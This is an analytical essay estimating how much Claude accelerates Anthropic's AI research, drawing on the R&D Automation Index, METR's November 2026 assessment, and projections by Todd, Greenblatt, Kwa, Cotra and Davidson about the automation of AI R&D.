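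Part of the rise by August may also reflect staff learning to use abilities that Claude already had in the spring. Those who got Mythos Preview in March may have needed months to learn which jobs they could hand over entirely. If so, the index will rise more slowly once they have learned this, unless new models keep arriving at the same rate.

Anthropic could test this by giving Opus 4.6 a sample of August's tasks, with August's tools and the same engineers, and rating the work in the usual way. If Opus 4.6 led 15% of that work, better models would account for less than half of the rise. The company could also check whether the index jumped in the weeks after each new model became available or climbed steadily in between.

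### Two points and many curves

Forecasters can use the index to estimate when Claude will lead half of the work, or nearly all of it. The index rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, and the estimate depends mostly on which curve they fit to those figures.

A straight line through the February and August figures rises about 4.2 percentage points a month, reaching 50% around February 2027 and 90% in late November 2027. But a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, and new technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A logistic curve has this S shape. It assumes that the odds, the work Claude leads divided by the work it doesn't, grow by the same factor every month. The odds went from 1/99 to 26/74, a factor of about 35 in six months, or about 1.8 a month. At that rate Claude's share passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027.

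Other curves fit equally well. The threshold effect produces one of them. If Claude's closeness to leading each category follows a bell curve, and Claude improves steadily at every category, the share again follows an S shape but rises slightly more slowly. Another is a logistic curve that levels off at 50%, which might happen if people kept half of the categories because those depend on judgment. All four curves below pass through 1% and 26%.

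| Curve | May 2026 | November 2026 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14% | 39% | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Logistic, levels off at 100% | 6% | 67% | October 2026 | Around February 2027 |
| Bell curve, steady improvement | 7% | 58% | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| Logistic, levels off at 50% | 6% | 44% | Never | Never |

Two points can't show which of these curves is right, because each can be fitted to pass through both. A value for May would help rule out the straight line but would hardly distinguish the three S-shaped curves, which differ by about one percentage point that month. By November they differ by up to 23 points, so one new value from Anthropic would help more than any further analysis of the old ones.

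Claude's share seems more likely to follow an S-curve than a straight line because it started so close to zero. The March figure of 1%, if it is a separate measurement, also fits an S-curve better. It is harder to guess whether the curve will level off well below 100%. The categories Claude already leads are probably the easier ones, and the rest include choosing problems and judging results, where it has been weakest.

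The forecasts are also sensitive to errors in the two values. The logistic curve is especially sensitive to the February value, which is given only as "under 1%". If the true share in February was 0.1%, the curve reaches 90% by late November 2026, but if it was 5%, the curve doesn't reach 90% until June 2027. A lower starting point makes the forecast faster because Claude's share must then have risen further in the same six months. If the judge model's mistakes had turned a true 16% in August into 26%, the logistic curve starting from 1% would reach 90% in April 2027 instead of February.

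All of these dates assume that AI companies don't coordinate on a slower pace, which Anthropic expects would shift its numbers.

### Benjamin Todd's projection

In a projection published in November, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 . He also estimated that AI R&D could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes the projection to support the view that recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

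The first date is reasonable if "leading" means that Claude leads more than half of the work. Even the straight line passes 50% by February 2027 and reaches 68% in June, and the two curves that level off at 100% are above 90% well before June. Todd would be wrong only if the index leveled off early, slowed down a lot, or contained a large error. If the true share in August was 16%, for example, the straight line would reach only about 41% in June 2027.

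The second date has much less support. If the linear trend continued, Claude would lead about 93% of the work in December 2027, which may be what Todd means by near full automation. But full automation in the strict sense requires AL5. The index has recorded no work at that level, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and the move to AL5 depends partly on company policy. The 93% figure would also exclude any new jobs that people had taken on since July 2026.

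Todd adds that other methods give similar results. That supports the projection somewhat, but less than if the methods were independent. Several of them extend the same recent surge in AI progress, and some use Anthropic's own data, so they could all be wrong if the surge fades. Mowshowitz takes the short timelines seriously, but also allows that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could hit bottlenecks, or that the companies could stop or be made to stop.

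The index's value for November would be a first test of these projections. A value near 60% or higher would make Todd's mid-2027 date look too late. A value around 40% would fit both the straight line, on which Claude leads most of the work by spring, and the curve on which it never leads most of it.

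## From share of work to speed of progress

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026. How much faster the company's models improved as a result depends on how much time Claude saved and how long everything else took, including the experiments, so the speedup isn't necessarily 26%. Estimates of the speedup in 2026 range from a factor of about 1.5 to 12, mostly because they measure different things.

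### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job. If the part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose Claude does the work it leads ten times as fast as people used to do it. Out of every 100 hours of work, 74 stay the same and the other 26 shrink to 2.6. The total is now 76.6 hours, so the work gets done 1.3 times as fast. Even if Claude needed no time, the work would get done only 1.35 times as fast.

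Claude also saves time on work it doesn't lead. About 65% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates"). If this work gets done twice as fast, its 65 hours shrink to 32.5. Adding 2.6 hours for the work Claude leads (AL4) and 9 hours for the lower levels gives 44.1 hours, an overall speedup of about 2.3 times. In this example, the AL3 work saves 32.5 hours, while the AL4 work behind the headline figure saves 23.4, less than half of the total time saved.

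The speedups of ten and two are invented, and a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without getting any faster.

The calculation also assumes that the shares measure the time people would need to do the work without AI. If the shares count tasks instead, and Claude mostly leads short ones, the 26% might cover only 10% of that time. A tenfold speedup on that 10% would make the whole job 1.1 times as fast.

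The answer changes again if the shares measure the time that work takes now, with Claude's help. Every 100 hours of August's work would then have taken about 400 hours without AI (9 + 130 + 260), a speedup of four. But people would not have done some of that work without AI. For this reason METR, in its survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, tried to measure how much more value people create with AI rather than how much faster they finish their current tasks. In METR's example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save a lot of time, but the dashboard may not be worth much.

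### How people use the time they save

Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays the same, but researchers write more code when code becomes easier to produce. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used the eightfold rise in daily code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate this effect.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. The other half of the work limits how much research gets done, so the amount of code can at most double, however fast Claude writes it. Since the amount rose eightfold, people must have changed how they work, perhaps by running a quick simulation where they would once have argued about what it would show.

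Kwa models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use when several inputs contribute to an output and can partly replace one another. If coding and other work have equal weight, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would give only 1.8 for an eightfold speedup in coding. Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work and got nearly the same answer over a wide range, but this is a mathematical coincidence of the number eight. The answer would depend heavily on how easily code can replace other work if Kwa had used the more than 45-fold figure that Anthropic gave for the third quarter.

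The estimate also assumes each line of code is worth as much as before. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same function, and helps less with the most important code, the result falls to about two. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

### Computing power as the other input

Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Markus Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But if a team can now prepare ten experiments a week instead of three, and its cluster has room for only five, it prepares more than three times as many but completes only two-thirds more. The team can choose which five to run, but that helps only if somebody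 can tell in advance which are best.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a rough formula for how much AI speeds up AI R&D. It uses "serial labor acceleration", *L*, which is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, at everything they do, to achieve the same without AI. Greenblatt estimates that AI R&D speeds up by a factor of *L* to the power of 0.55 if computing power for experiments stays the same, so doubling *L* would make AI R&D about 1.5 times as fast.

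Greenblatt also thinks that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, while the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to speed up. The overall speed of progress, compared with no AI, is then:

(2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

When *L* is 2, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast.

These formulas leave out the growth of the computing clusters. Kwa estimates that the clusters grow about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's weights would multiply total research input by about 1.6 each year even if researchers got no faster. Computing power limits the gain from AI at any given moment, but that limit rises as the clusters grow.

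### The dispute over fourfold output

The median answer in Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff was a fourfold gain in output. If that means a labor acceleration of four, then under Greenblatt's formula overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, not far from double.

Anthropic drew a much less dramatic conclusion in its April system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would mean about 40-fold. Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough, and cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eightfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold labor acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast.

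Much of this dispute is about how badly a shortage of chips holds researchers back, which the exponent of 0.55 represents. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes a labor acceleration of 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, slightly outside that range. Anthropic may know better than Greenblatt how long its experiments wait for chips, but it had not published the reasoning behind its estimate, so outsiders could not tell whether that explained the difference.

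The other possibility is that the poll doesn't measure labor acceleration. Someone who answers "four times" may mean that last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI, including tasks that only AI made worth doing. They may also mean that Claude is like having three extra colleagues. Greenblatt points out that three extra colleagues are worth much less than working four times as fast, presumably because a larger team spends more time coordinating. Greenblatt guessed that the labor acceleration at the time was only about 1.55 times. If Greenblatt had believed it was four times, the expected time until AI could automate coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3.

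People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa mentions a 2025 METR trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI partly explains that result, so it applies less to Anthropic's staff, but it is still a good reason not to accept the median without question.

The table below applies Greenblatt's formula to several estimates of labor acceleration.

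| Source of the estimate | Labor acceleration | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl example, only the AL4 work gets faster | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess after the April system card | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Amdahl example, AL3 work also gets faster | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's estimate for coding agents alone | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Median answer in the March poll | 4 | 1.8 |

None of these estimates reaches a doubling. The index can't narrow the range much, because it doesn't measure how much time Claude saves at each level. Greenblatt lists the fraction of work done by AI as a separate notion of uplift and thinks it is hard to convert into labor acceleration.

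### The Risk Report of August 2026

By August, Anthropic was much closer to reporting a doubling. Its *Risk Report* for that month said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible.

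METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two instead of less than two. The criticism is fair, because no available method can tell 1.97 from 2, and someone who read only the public version could easily have thought the figure was well below two.

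The line matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version that took effect in July. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of the research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

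This appears to be the early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed. METR also judged that the risk of catastrophe was low. The two judgments are compatible, because a useful early warning has to come before the danger is high. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

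### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

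The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got results between 1.1 and 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption about difficulty matters because a new model often solves problems that no earlier model could, and how many points it gains depends on how much harder those problems are.

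The starting date of the faster trend can matter even more when there are few models to compare. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's calculations from the spring. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, the models' rate of improvement rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor depends largely on the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came only two months later.

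Such a jump could have been a one-time gain, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone allow this reading but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. METR dated each of those models by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. METR itself concluded only that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the 1.9 could be Anthropic catching up.

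METR combined these results with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably growing at about double the earlier pace, though METR added that a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because Claude is strongest on them, and METR is uncertain how ability on them relates to broader real-world ability.

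### What METR could not publish or check

METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

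The reason Anthropic gave is credible, because explaining why one company's research got faster could help its competitors. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR disclosed two facts that bear on that trust. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

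The assessment doesn't confirm the 26%. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists data that includes training metrics, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model, but not the R&D Automation Index. METR may have seen the index among the company's data on AI use, but the published findings don't show that it checked the ratings or used them in its estimate. The AECI figure comes from benchmark scores alone, so it would be the same even if the index were badly wrong.

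METR did plan to check another part of Anthropic's September post, the division of computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, but it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

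Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents were doing very little AI research then, so a new training method was probably the main cause. METR's reference period began at almost the same time. If Anthropic's models followed the wider trend, the recent doubling came on top of an earlier near-doubling.

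If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, as in METR's central figures, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress with AI is then about 1.7 times as fast as without it. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labor acceleration of about 3.5.

This is compatible with the index. Suppose again that the shares measure time and that Claude does the work it leads ten times as fast. For labor to be 3.5 times as fast overall, AL3 work would have to be nearly four times as fast. If people can shift between kinds of work as easily as in Kwa's model, a factor of about 2.7 would be enough. Both speedups are larger than the doubling in the Amdahl example but not implausible, especially since Claude's share of the work had probably risen further by October. Most of the time saved would again come from the AL3 work.

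### Cotra's case for a tenfold labor speedup

Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

METR's figures support this only if the policy's second condition is easy to meet. Strictly speaking, AI did not cause a doubling if it caused only 80% of one. But Cotra may still be right, because the condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause. AI may also have helped somewhat during the reference period, which would make its full contribution larger than the comparison shows.

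Cotra's larger claim is that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speedup.
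2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic then needs ever more labor to keep up the new pace, so the acceleration today may have to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and calls the estimate very uncertain. The first two steps are close to Greenblatt's reasoning, with slightly different numbers. Cotra's figure is about twice Greenblatt's because of the third step. That step is reasonable in principle, since a company that makes discoveries twice as fast will also run out of easy ones sooner, but it is hard to measure how quickly this happens.

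Cotra cites as support informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. The polls have all the problems of the March poll and probably attract more votes from enthusiasts.

A tenfold speedup is also hard to reconcile with the index. If 9 of every 100 hours of work were at levels where Claude makes little difference, a tenfold speedup would leave only one hour for the work that used to take the other 91. The constraint is looser if people can shift between kinds of work, but under Kwa's model AL3 work would still have to go about 14 times as fast if AL4 work went ten times as fast. That seems too fast for work in which a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together. The index might understate Claude's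 role, and Claude's share will have grown since August, but a three- to fivefold labor acceleration fits the published evidence better than a tenfold one.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads within a year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

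Mowshowitz reads the report similarly and wasn't surprised by it. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier, and people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz argues that anyone shocked by METR's result had already made a mistake. Greenblatt, for one, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is what the formula gives for a labor acceleration between about 1.5 and 2.

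Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck also calls for caution, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it and outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or which bottlenecks it considered.

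Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He now expects AI to fully automate AI R&D considerably sooner than he did before, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realized. But he thinks the METR report provides only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power.

For progress to keep accelerating, better models have to provide much more research labor, that labor has to produce much more research, and the research has to produce still better models. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for the first step, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labor. The report is weaker evidence for the second. The doubling at Anthropic counts against some economists' argument that extra labor achieves little unless computing power grows just as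 fast. But a shortage of computing power could become serious later, as the gap between labor and computing power widens.

Davidson also suggests that some of the best algorithms may work only in very large models. If so, researchers could discover them only as fast as the company built larger clusters, however quickly Claude designed and ran small experiments. Davidson thinks the third link is a little stronger than it seemed before, because some of the recent gain came from progress being easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. The change is small if most of the acceleration came from AI adding labor.

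A shortage of research judgment could also slow the process. METR's evidence might not reveal such a shortage because, as Lorica notes, much of it came from tasks with clear answers.

Davidson's position seems the most reasonable of these. The acceleration is probably real and AI is probably its main cause, but one doubling is weak evidence about what happens after several more. Anthropic's next figures should provide better evidence. If computing power or human judgment is becoming the bottleneck, Claude's share of the work will keep rising while AECI grows at about its current rate. If the acceleration is causing further acceleration, AECI will grow faster as well. Davidson warns that even without that feedback, full automation of AI R&D would make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with it.
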